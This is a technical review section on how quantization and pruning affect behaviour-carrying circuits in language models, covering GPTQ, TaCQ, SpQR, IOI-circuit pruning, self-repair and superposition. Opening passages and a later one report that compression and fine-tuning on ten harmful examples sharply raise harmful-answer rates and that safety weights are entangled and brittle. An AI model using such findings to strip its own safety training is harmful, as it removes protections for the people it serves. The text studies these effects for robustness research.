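The strongest evidence that quantization damages safety comes from Chen and colleagues. In their attack with varied sampling, AWQ at four bits raised the share of harmful answers on both of their models by about five points or more in every setting. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Al Hakim and colleagues, who also applied AWQ to Gemma-7B-Instruct and varied the sampling, but saw harmful answers fall slightly, from 9.3% to 8.7%. The two groups used different prompts and judges. It is also puzzling that AWQ did almost as much harm at eight bits as at four, 35.5% against 37.1% in one setting for Llama. An eight-bit grid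 is 17 times finer, so if rounding were the cause, the damage should have been much smaller.

Some of the most alarming figures in the same study come from fine-tuning on harmful examples. QLoRA, a quantization method that includes fine-tuning, produced a model that gave harmful answers 85.3% of the time after training on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning the uncompressed model on ten harmful examples raised its rate from 0.3% to 50%.

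Quantization damages safety more below four bits. In a separate test of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers with AWQ rose from 17.4% at four bits to 29.5% at three and 38.6% at two. Q-resafe kept the share to 5.9% at three bits and 12.4% at two, but it did so by retraining the model. Neither they nor Al Hakim and colleagues tested protection without retraining below four bits.

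## Why can a circuit fail when its own weights are untouched?

Protecting a circuit removes the error in its own weights, but the circuit still takes its inputs from the compressed part of the model. Suppose compression changes one layer's weight matrix from W to W′ and its input from x to x′. The change in the layer's output splits exactly into two parts:

W′x′ − Wx = (W′ − W)x′ + W(x′ − x)

Protecting the layer keeps W′ equal to W, so the first part is zero. The second part is the original weights applied to the shift in the input, and protecting the layer does not reduce it.

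A similar estimate works for a whole circuit with non-linear steps between its layers. If the circuit's input shifts by d, its output shifts by about

J · d

where J, the circuit's sensitivity, holds the derivative of each output with respect to each input. TaCQ uses the same kind of straight-line estimate, but for a change in a weight.

In a transformer, almost any earlier component can contribute to d, because every attention head reads the sum of what all earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The Name Mover head with the largest direct effect in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is in the tenth layer, so its input includes the output of 108 heads and nine MLP layers.

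### A shift that reverses the answer

Suppose a protected unit computes h1 − h2, and the model answers "Mary" if the result is positive and "John" if it is negative. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.8, the result is +0.2. Compressing the earlier layers changes the inputs to 0.9 and 1.0. The unit now returns −0.1 and the model answers "John", although no protected weight has changed. Here J is (1, −1) and the change in the inputs, d, is (−0.1, +0.2), so the result changes by J · d = −0.3.

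The inputs changed by 10% and 25%, but the output changed by 150%, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If compression had raised both inputs by 0.2, the output would have stayed the same, so the harm doesn't depend only on the size of the shift. It also depends on the margin. With shifts a third as large, the unit would have returned +0.1 and the answer would still have been right. This may be one reason why mild compression often does no visible harm to a behaviour that stronger compression destroys.

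Attention heads routinely make this kind of comparison. The ratio of a head's attention to two names depends exponentially on the difference between their scores, so shifting that difference by 2 changes the ratio by a factor of about 7.4.

In the example, changing a protected weight would repair the damage, but freezing the weight prevents this. If the weight on h1 rose from 1 to 1.2, the unit would return 1.2 × 0.9 − 1.0 = +0.08, which is positive again.

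The repair works only if compression shifts different inputs in a similar way. Suppose another sentence, for which "John" is the right answer, gives the unit inputs of 0.9 and 1.0 both before and after compression. The adjusted unit gets that sentence wrong. No change to the unit can get both sentences right, because they need different answers but now give it identical inputs.

### GPT-2 with its heads intact

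In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka reported a failure of this kind in the IOI circuit. They made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons. They chose what to remove either at random or by weight magnitude. To remove a neuron, they set the weights into and out of it to zero. They didn't retrain any of the models.

The table shows results on 300 IOI sentences, along with perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.

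| What they removed | Share | Logit difference | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.94 | 94.8 | 11.5 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 30% | −2.48 | 17.7 | 74.6 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 50% | −1.32 | 33.7 | 262.3 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 70% | −0.69 | 42.2 | 18,934 |
| Neurons, at random | 30% | −0.90 | 35.6 | 102.1 |
| Heads, by magnitude | 30% | 0.20 | 51.4 | 23.4 |
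| Heads, by magnitude | 50% | −0.20 | 45.7 | 41.2 |
| Heads, by magnitude | 70% | −0.11 | 47.9 | 83.8 |
| Heads, at random | 30% | −0.71 | 36.4 | 140.1 |

Pruning only neurons leaves the circuit's 26 attention heads intact, which is the most that any method of protecting them could do. Yet removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude cut accuracy from 94.8% to 17.7%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the model had become systematically wrong. The average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 19 to 1 for the right name before pruning and about 12 to 1 for the wrong name afterwards.

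The Name Movers still copied a name, but the wrong one. One gave 5% of its attention to "Mary" and 65% to "John", and another gave 12% to "Mary" and 60% to "John". The second head also survived in the model that had 30% of its heads pruned by magnitude, where it gave 54% to "Mary" and 8% to "John". Its weights were the same in both models, so the difference must have come from its input.

The Name Movers' direct contribution to the logit difference went from +3.58 to −1.10. The Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, also changed sign, from −2.09 to about +0.48. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count this change as further harm, but a positive contribution favours "Mary", so it offset a little of the damage. The change would be expected if these heads had also switched their attention to "John" and were now lowering that name's logit.

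Misdirected heads explain only part of the failure. Based on the published figures, the circuit's four main classes of head account for about three fifths of the drop in the logit difference. The rest must come from other parts of the model, probably including the pruned MLPs, so correcting the heads' inputs might not have fully restored the behaviour.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the mechanism "context poisoning". In their account, the heads can't find "Mary" without information from the MLPs about which name is which and where each occurred. Measurements of the model's internal vectors partly support this. On a similarity index from 0 to 1, the pruned model's vectors matched the original's at 0.95 in the early layers but only 0.51 in the late ones, where the Name Movers are.

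Another measurement is harder to explain. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a dictionary of features. One trained on the unpruned model and applied to the pruned model had a relative error of 156 at layer 1, compared with 0.44 on the unpruned model. By layer 6 the error was 0.67, slightly lower than the unpruned model's 0.80. Either the early disruption had faded by then, or the autoencoder's error doesn't reflect whatever was causing the Name Movers to err.

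Pruning heads by magnitude had a different effect because it deleted much of the circuit. The heads with the smallest weights happened to include many of those that write the answer. At 30% pruning, it had removed ten of the 26 circuit heads, and at 50% the Name Movers contributed nothing. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Random pruning left some Name Movers in place but removed heads that normally supply their input, and the model again ranked the wrong name above the right one.

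On this task, keeping the output heads but damaging their inputs was worse than losing the heads. Pruning more neurons brought accuracy back up towards 50%, apparently because the heads could no longer distinguish the names at all. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning could reverse a safety behaviour in the same way, but acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, since GPT-2 has no safety training.

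In a repeat of the experiment, the task was to give a war an end year later than its start year, which the unpruned model does correctly 94.0% of the time. Removing 30% of the heads by magnitude reduced accuracy to 66.1%, but removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude reduced it to 0.2%. Removing 30% of the neurons at random reduced it to 33.8%.

Neurons mattered even more here, but for a different reason. MLPs do much of the year comparison, so pruning neurons removes part of the circuit itself.

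### How far the GPT-2 result goes

The pruning in this experiment did far more general damage than a useful compression method would. Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude multiplied perplexity by about 6.5. When Hatefi and colleagues removed half of Llama-3-8B's weights with Wanda, perplexity was multiplied by only 1.6, although on different text. The circuits in a usefully compressed model might therefore receive much less distorted inputs than they did here.

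The study also covers one small model with one random seed, so each randomly pruned version depends on a single draw. Larger models may have more heads that can do the same job. The researchers did not deliberately protect anything in any version. The most useful addition would have been to identify the neurons the IOI heads rely on, spare them, and prune the same number of others.

It is also unclear which neurons the magnitude method removed. The paper describes the method as removing the neurons with the smallest weights, which is standard, but attributes the severe damage to the removal of those with the largest. If the method did remove the largest, the damage is unsurprising and tells us little about ordinary magnitude pruning.

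If the pruning removed the neurons with the smallest weights, something else must explain the damage. The researchers may have ranked neurons across the whole model, so a layer with small weights could have lost far more than 30% of its neurons, whereas random pruning took the same share from every layer. In either case, the attention heads kept their original weights, so the result still shows that an intact head can copy the wrong name when its input changes.

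### What error compensation can repair

GPTQ adjusts weights as it goes, which raises the question of whether it could adjust a protected circuit to cope with its new inputs. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, treat each layer separately and look for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where X contains the layer's inputs on the calibration data. After rounding a weight w_q, GPTQ changes the weights in the same row that it has not yet rounded by

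δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

Here quant(w_q) is the rounded value, and the matrix H = 2XXᵀ measures how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. The numerator is the rounding error, and the other terms determine how to spread the compensation over the remaining weights.

With only two weights the formula becomes simple. Suppose both inputs have an average square of 1 and a correlation of c, measured around zero. Then

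change in second weight = c × rounding error of first weight

If rounding lowers the first weight by 0.1 and c is 0.8, GPTQ raises the second weight by 0.08. This reduces the average squared error in the output from 0.0100 to 0.0036. Compensation can remove the error entirely when the inputs are always equal, as in the earlier example with four weights, but it can't help when they are unrelated.

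The weights GPTQ rounds last have few others left to compensate for them. In the matrices they examined, Dettmers and colleagues found isolated sensitive weights more often towards the right-hand side, which GPTQ reaches last, and they think this lack of compensation is probably the reason. Overall, though, the order seems to matter little. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order did nearly as well as always rounding next the weight that would add the least error. A fixed order also lets GPTQ process every row at once, so it can quantize a model with 175 billion weights in about four GPU-hours.

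In TaCQ, Xiao and colleagues keep the protected weights frozen during this process, so those weights can't be adjusted to compensate for rounding error in the others. If the second weight in the example were protected, the squared error would stay at 0.0100. A real row has thousands of other weights that can compensate, and TaCQ usually protects only about 0.35% of weights, so freezing them probably adds little error. It could add more with a protected set as large as the 60% that Al Hakim and colleagues used for safety.

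SpQR, whose 16-bit weights can still adjust, also accounts for compensation when choosing which weights to keep in 16 bits. *QuantEase* (2023) explains that SpQR scores each weight by the smallest error the layer could have if that weight were rounded and all the others were free to adjust. In the two-weight example, this score is 0.0036 instead of 0.0100. SpQR therefore gives its extra bits to weights whose rounding error the others can't compensate for.

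Neither method corrects the inputs. GPTQ compares the original and quantized weights on the same X, so if a layer's weights don't change, the measured error is zero whatever X contains. In the h1 − h2 example, both outputs would be −0.1 on the compressed inputs, so GPTQ would make no correction. To get a weight of 1.2, a method has to fit the original model's output, +0.2, using the compressed model's inputs.

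Letting protected weights adjust during GPTQ or SpQR can therefore offset rounding in their own layer, but not damage arriving from earlier layers.

### Freezing, adjusting and retraining

Retraining after compression can correct both kinds of error, because it judges the model by its final output. Q-resafe takes this approach.

Another option is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices alongside the existing ones. In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) combined LoRA with pruning and quantization on Llama-3-8B and report that applying it after quantization restored accuracy effectively. They did not protect a circuit, but in principle LoRA could correct a circuit's output without changing its weights, because only the added matrices would be adjusted.

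| Method | What happens to the chosen weights | Which errors it can offset |
|---|---|---|
| TaCQ | They keep their original values | Only rounding in the same layer, using the unprotected weights |
| SpQR | They stay at 16 bits but can move | Rounding in the same layer, using the chosen weights too |
| Q-resafe | Training changes them after quantization | Errors from any layer that affect the final output |
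| LoRA after quantization | They can stay fixed while added matrices learn a correction | Errors from any layer that affect the final output |

Frozen weights don't necessarily perform worse in practice. TaCQ beat SpQR on grade-school mathematics even when both used groups of 16 weights. But the two methods also protect different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. That would take an experiment that protects the same weights in two versions of the model, freezing them in one and letting them adjust in the other.

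Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether a circuit has been preserved. The model may learn a new way to produce the same answers, or acquire abilities it didn't have before, as Q-resafe's gain in helpfulness over the uncompressed model suggests. This may not matter to someone who only needs the behaviour, but someone who protected a circuit because they understood how it worked would have to study it again.

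### Pruning first or quantizing first

Developers often both prune and quantize a model. Kim and colleagues propose that the weaker step, the one that lowers performance less when used alone, should come first. Many earlier studies assumed that the order makes no difference.

One experiment combined pruning 5% of a language model with quantizing it using QuaRot, which stores both weights and activations (the values passed between layers) with fewer bits. The pruning method was either SparseGPT, which removes individual weights, or SLEB, which removes whole sections of a layer. The table shows how much higher perplexity was when quantization came before pruning.

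| Bits | SparseGPT | SLEB |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 9.4 |

Down to five bits the order barely matters. At four bits, quantizing is by far the stronger step, and doing it first is disastrous.

The SLEB column helps explain how this happens. From eight bits to six, the difference is exactly zero because SLEB removed the same sections in either order. At five bits and below, quantizing first changed which sections it removed. So an importance ranking can go out of date when another compression step changes the model. TaCQ's ranking may have this weakness, because its gradients come from the unquantized model. Kim and colleagues didn't test a protected set, so we don't know how often the change would be large enough to matter.

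QuaRot rotates the model's vectors before quantizing to spread out unusually large values. Pruning a rotated model did much more harm than pruning an unrotated one, partly because rotation changes which weights the pruning method selects. A list of protected weights made before rotation would also no longer apply, since each weight in a rotated matrix is a mixture of many original ones.

The rule of putting the stronger step later also held when Kim and colleagues split pruning into two rounds with quantization in between, and when they gave the layers of an image classifier different numbers of bits. These experiments support the rule better here than their mathematical argument does, because the argument assumes that errors in different layers don't affect each other. In GPT-2, damage to the MLPs misdirected attention heads several layers later.

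### When one component's precision depends on another's

The clearest measurements of how components affect one another come from models that control robots. In *Quantize by Doing*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied four such models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They quantized weights and activations by plain rounding and counted how often each model completed tasks in simulation.

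An experiment on the π0.5 model quantized two groups of layers in the part that generates actions. One group carries out attention and the other controls how vectors are normalized. The rest of the model stayed at full precision.

| Attention layers | Normalization controls | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Full precision | 99.0 |
| 4 bits | Full precision | 98.0 |
| Full precision | 4 bits | 93.5 |
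| 4 bits | 4 bits | 1.5 |

Quantizing the two groups separately lowered the success rate by 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points. Quantizing both made the model fail almost every time, although adding the separate losses would predict 92.5% success. Scoring each group alone would therefore suggest that neither needs much protection, even though protecting either one would have prevented nearly all the damage.

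Compressing other parts of the model more heavily can also make a component less sensitive. In another test on π0.5, Xu and colleagues varied the precision of the activations in the action part's MLP and in three other groups.

| Activations in the other three groups | MLP activations at 6 bits | MLP activations at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 97.5% success | 74.0% success |
| 4 bits | 99.0% success | 98.5% success |

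Reducing the MLP from six bits to four lowers the score by 23.5 points when the other groups are at six bits, but by only half a point when they are at four. The reason is unclear. The errors from the different groups may partly cancel, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The paper's own method therefore tests each change with the rest of the model at its current precision. Starting from full precision, it lowers the precision of one group by one step, runs the robot in simulation, and keeps the change if enough attempts still succeed. After each accepted change, it can retry changes it rejected earlier. Each run of the method takes 600 to 970 new simulated attempts.

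On π0.5 the new method reached 98.5% success, while three methods that score groups from separate measurements reached 52.0%, 27.5% and 0% with the same bit budget. Some of this gap may come from judging the model by task success instead of by a substitute such as error in the predicted movement. But a simpler score based on movement error matched the new method on a second model, came within a point of it on a third, and did slightly better on the fourth.

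The interactions may also depend on the use of plain rounding. With it, π0.5 never succeeded when every group had four-bit weights and activations. HoloQ-VLA, which rotates the vectors before rounding, reached 99.0% success on the same tasks at that precision. A better quantizer can keep the shifts small enough that choosing what to protect hardly matters.

A model's errors can also change its later inputs. If a robot makes a slightly wrong movement, its camera captures a different image, so even a component kept at full precision soon receives different input. Something similar happens when a language model writes, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

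Settings that work on one set of inputs can also fail on another. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models for a real robot arm, then applied the precision settings they had chosen in simulation. One model, X-VLA, picked up a cube in 13 of 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 uncompressed. The other, π0.5, succeeded in all six trials uncompressed but in none with the chosen settings, and it never sent the command to close its gripper. With eight bits for all its weights and activations, it succeeded in five of six.

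Six trials is a small sample, but a change from six successes to none is unlikely to be chance. The researchers didn't identify the cause. J depends on both the weights, which fine-tuning had changed, and the images, which the real camera had changed.

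## What happens when a behaviour is spread out, duplicated or shares weights with others?

Wang and colleagues had already mapped the IOI circuit, so the GPT-2 pruning study could check which parts of it had survived. Most behaviours have not been mapped, and some may have no compact circuit because thousands of weights each contribute a little. A component may also do almost nothing until another one fails. The same weights may serve several behaviours, so protecting one behaviour means protecting parts of the others.

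### Many small contributions

Suppose a behaviour depends on 1,000 weights whose importance scores total 1,000. If importance is concentrated, ten weights might score 80 each while the other 990 share the remaining 200 equally. If it is spread out, scores might fall evenly from 2 for the top-ranked weight to almost nothing for the last. The table shows how much of the total importance a protected set of the highest-scoring weights covers.

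| Weights protected | Concentrated | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 (1%) | 80% | 2% |
| Top 200 (20%) | 84% | 36% |
| Top 600 (60%) | 92% | 84% |

In the flat case, it takes about 553 weights to reach 80% of the total importance. The ranking is perfectly accurate in both cases, but it helps less in the flat case, where the best 200 weights capture only 36% of the total and a random 200 would capture about 20%. Neighbours in the flat ranking also differ by just 0.002 points, so a little noise in the scores would reorder much of the list.

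Weights in a real network interact, so their importance doesn't add up this neatly. Still, a cut-off such as the top 0.35% means little without knowing what share of the total score lies above it.

Memorised text may be spread across many attention heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing heads while a model was running cut its word-for-word reproduction of memorised passages by 44% to 94%, across three models and two benchmarks. Ordinary text prediction held up, at least on the benchmark used to identify the redundant heads. Different criteria picked different heads, yet removing them still reduced memorisation, which suggests that no small group of heads is responsible. If so, sparing a few heads would not be enough to protect a memorised passage.

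There may be a simpler explanation, though. Reproducing a passage word for word requires getting every token right, so small drops in accuracy add up. A model that picks the right token 99% of the time reproduces a 50-token passage 61% of the time, but at 95% it succeeds only 8% of the time. Slight damage anywhere could therefore cause a large drop, even if recall depended mostly on a few heads. Comparing the results with those for equally predictable passages that the model hadn't memorised would help separate the two explanations, but the study leaves this to future work.

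A model can also use different neurons for different examples of the same behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, on six tasks that included IOI, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest scores, then kept the units listed for at least half of the examples.

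They mostly scored units with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the altered input and the original, instead of relying on a single straight-line estimate. Recurring units typically made up 89% of an example's list when the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 4% when they were single MLP neurons.

A fixed list would therefore leave out most of the neurons that matter to any one example. The few that recur across examples are still worth including. Averaged over tasks, removing them reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy. On IOI, however, removing the recurring neurons did not change accuracy.

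### Backups that do little until something breaks

Other behaviours have a backup component. For example, a primary head might write 2 in favour of the right answer, while a backup head writes max(0, 2 − primary output) to make up any shortfall.

| State of the model | Primary | Backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup removed | 2 | – | 2 |
| Primary removed | – | 2 | 2 |
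| Primary weakened | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Primary weakened, backup removed | 1 | – | 1 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one component at a time would rate both as unnecessary. Direct attribution would identify the primary head but give the backup a score of zero. A compression method that relied on these scores would prune the backup, leaving nothing to compensate if the primary head's output later fell. That could happen even if the primary head's weights were stored at full precision, because a shift in its inputs can also reduce its output.

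*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this kind of compensation in a model recalling facts. Knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. It is puzzling that a model would learn this, since nothing removes its layers in normal use.

Ordinary scores easily miss backup heads, such as those in the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal of GPT-2 small's three Name Movers. The logit difference again fell only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then ranked the other 141 heads by several scores and calculated how often a backup head came above a non-backup head. A random order would put the backup head first half the time. The best attribution score computed on the intact model did so 67% of the time, and EAP-IG did so 58% of the time.

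Their own score tests each head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head once the Name Movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

In the example above, the damage from removing the backup rises from 0 to 2 once the primary head is gone. When the researchers ranked heads in the real model by how much this damage grew, a backup came first 94% of the time. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. Holding the backups at their original output after removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had been compensating for the loss.

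The method requires the user to supply the primary set first, and running the model twice per candidate head would take a lot of compute in a large model. It also worked much less well beyond the known IOI backups. Across 12 other tests, covering four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was only 0.12. The experiments also removed whole heads, whereas quantization weakens nearly everything a little, which may activate different backups or none.

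Circuit-finding methods can also miss duplicate connections. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that existing methods recover all of a component's inputs when the component needs every one, but can miss some when any one of them is enough. It proposes patching activations from the altered sentence into the original and vice versa, then combining the results.

Some behaviours may have no backup worth protecting. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models represent whether something is alive, removed the circuit, and searched the remaining connections with the same method. It found no compact replacement, and the best candidates reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The search could have missed a large, diffuse backup.

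### Does self-repair help a compressed model?

Self-repair can limit the damage from compression as well as hide it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text by replacing the output of one attention head at a time:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. Such repair has been found in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was rarely complete and varied a lot from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, so that replacing a helpful head's output raised the right token's logit.

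Part of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before converting the final vector to logits, the model divides it by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division shrinks everything else less. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the lost head contributed 0.5. If the other contributions grow by 2%, the logit changes by

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

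which means that more than half of the loss has disappeared without any component responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, and that cancel less when there is less to cancel. Different prompts involve different neurons, which makes them hard to protect with a fixed list.

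Gupta and colleagues studied self-repair under quantization by rounding the ten most important name-copying heads of Pythia-410M to four bits on a deliberately poor grid. The heads' direct contribution to the correct name fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the network made up about two thirds of the loss.

They divide such repair into three parts:

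loss at the output = direct loss − released suppression − backup response − normalization

Released suppression comes from heads like the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to give. When the heads they counteract contribute less, they lower it less. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components supplied 0.51, and normalization supplied the rest.

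Repair was much weaker in larger models. The next table covers six Pythia models trained on the same text. The researchers removed heads that contributed roughly the same amount. A negative loss means the model preferred the right name more strongly after the removal. For the last column, they stopped the main backup heads from responding.

| Model size | Direct loss (logits) | Loss at the output | Loss with backups held |
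|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models lost nothing, while the three larger ones lost more than half of what the heads had contributed. The change therefore looks more like a step than a gradual decline. Suppression explains some of the difference, because the suppressing heads lowered the right name by 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, which left much less suppression to release.

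The larger models still have working backups, as the last column shows. But it took 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response in the 12-billion-weight model, compared with one in the 1-billion-weight model. The response may also include changes that cancel one another. A protected set with room for only one backup head would therefore be far less useful in the larger model.

Four-bit rounding on a better grid gave similar results. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose, though not steadily, from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. So a small model may be a poor guide to how much compression the same circuit can tolerate in a larger one.

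These experiments cover one task, and Gupta and colleagues left the suppressing heads uncompressed. Compressing a whole model would also damage the components that do the repair. Weaker repair in one circuit does not mean that larger models compress worse overall. In the two-bit tests with TaCQ, Qwen2.5-32B kept more of its exam accuracy than the 7B version did.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, heads that already oppose the answer in the intact model and oppose it less once the answer weakens. This disputes the idea that backup heads become active only after damage. All seven of the IOI heads that fitted the paper's law were counterweights. If this is right, an ordinary attribution score could find some of these heads, as long as it keeps large negative contributions as well as positive ones. Pruning them for opposing the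 right answer would also be risky, because the model would then have less suppression to release when the helpful heads weaken.

### Weights that serve several behaviours

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons. Elhage and colleagues described this in 2022 as superposition. With two neurons, three features can have the patterns

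A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the neurons' activity by that feature's pattern and adds up the results. When A alone is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, and a unit that ignores negative values responds only to A. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together, because when A and B are both present, the result for each is only about 0.5.

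Now suppose a compression method protects the first neuron, which A needs, and prunes the second. A still reads 1. But the activity for B is now (−0.5, 0), which reads as 0.25 for B and 0.25 for C, so B and C are indistinguishable. A test of A would show no damage. Protecting B would have required keeping both neurons, which would have protected all three features.

Language models reuse components across tasks. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, in which 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also took part in a task about the colours of objects. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when Gemma-3-12B rates pieces of text, the circuits for any two of the rating tasks share about half or more of their components.

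Such overlap could mean that the tasks use the same procedure, or just that every task needs those components. To find out, Li and Subramani compared how much accuracy each task lost when they removed its own circuit with how much it lost when they removed another task's. With circuits of heads and whole MLP layers chosen by EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With circuits of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. By this measure, a protected set made of whole components is hardly specific to its task.

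Much of the overlap is in MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever words mattered for the task. The shared components look general-purpose, but superposition would also produce overlap, since two tasks can use different features in the same layer.

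*K-MSHC* (2025) found that the attention heads most critical for checking sums in Gemma-9B were largely different from those most critical for solving word problems. A set of heads chosen to protect arithmetic on the basis of one kind of problem could therefore miss heads that matter for another kind.

Overlap does have an advantage, because protecting a component for one task also protects it for every other task that uses it.

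### Why subtracting general importance can backfire

Al Hakim and colleagues subtracted general importance. Because circuits overlap, this may leave the shared parts of a behaviour unprotected, which is another reason to doubt the subtraction.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests how much a strict subtraction might discard. Its circuits covered grammar tasks and tasks with no linguistic structure, and every circuit included every MLP layer. Leaving out the part they all shared cut each circuit to half its size or less.

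The components left after subtracting general importance may not be the ones that matter most. Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task, then removed each group. Removing the shared components did the most harm on five of the six tasks. Removing a task's exclusive components usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task, and the researchers suspect that some of these components are just noise in the scores. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on that task but only 25% of its accuracy on the others. Subtracting general importance would therefore have worked well for addition. Both studies either include or exclude each component, whereas subtracting only a fraction of general importance moves shared weights down the ranking without necessarily excluding them.

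Safety training raises the same difficulty. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that safety-relevant weights are sparse and partly entangled with general ability, and that freezing them during later training is not enough to preserve safety.

### Is there one circuit to find?

So far we have assumed that a behaviour has a definite circuit, even if it is large or hard to separate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

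They also tried to interpret each of the 85 subnetworks as a set of simple logic gates, and found an average of 536 interpretations that fitted each one's activity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' output. Preferring the smallest subnetwork didn't narrow the candidates to one.

These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and language models may behave differently. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model has to perform far more than four tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations. However, larger networks trained on a single gate had more explanations than smaller ones.

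Having many valid circuits is a bigger problem for explaining a network than for protecting one of its behaviours. If any of 85 subnetworks can produce the behaviour, protecting one may be enough. But Méloux and colleagues tested subnetworks with the rest of the network removed, whereas compression leaves a distorted version of the rest in place. A subnetwork that gives the right answer alone may give the wrong one when distorted signals from the rest of the network are added to its own.

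In language models, the circuit found can depend more on the search method than on the task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a layer-wise relevance propagation signal. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components that EAP-IG chose were MLP layers.

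The heads a model uses for a task can also depend on how the prompt is written. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, 73% of the heads it identified for a task were the same for both. Calibration data written in only one style could therefore miss heads that matter when users write in the other.

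The result also depends on what replaces a removed component. Suppose a head writes 2.0 on half of the prompts and 2.2 on the rest. Replacing its output with the average, 2.1, changes it by only 0.1, so the head looks unimportant. Replacing it with zero changes it by at least 2.0. Researchers looking for circuits often replace a head's output with its average or with its output on an altered sentence, while pruning sets the output to zero. A circuit found by averaging may therefore leave out a head whose pruning would badly damage the model.

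*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examined how much such choices affect faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's performance. In three published circuits, including the one for IOI, small, reasonable changes in method often gave significantly different scores. A score of "87% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers removed the rest of the model.

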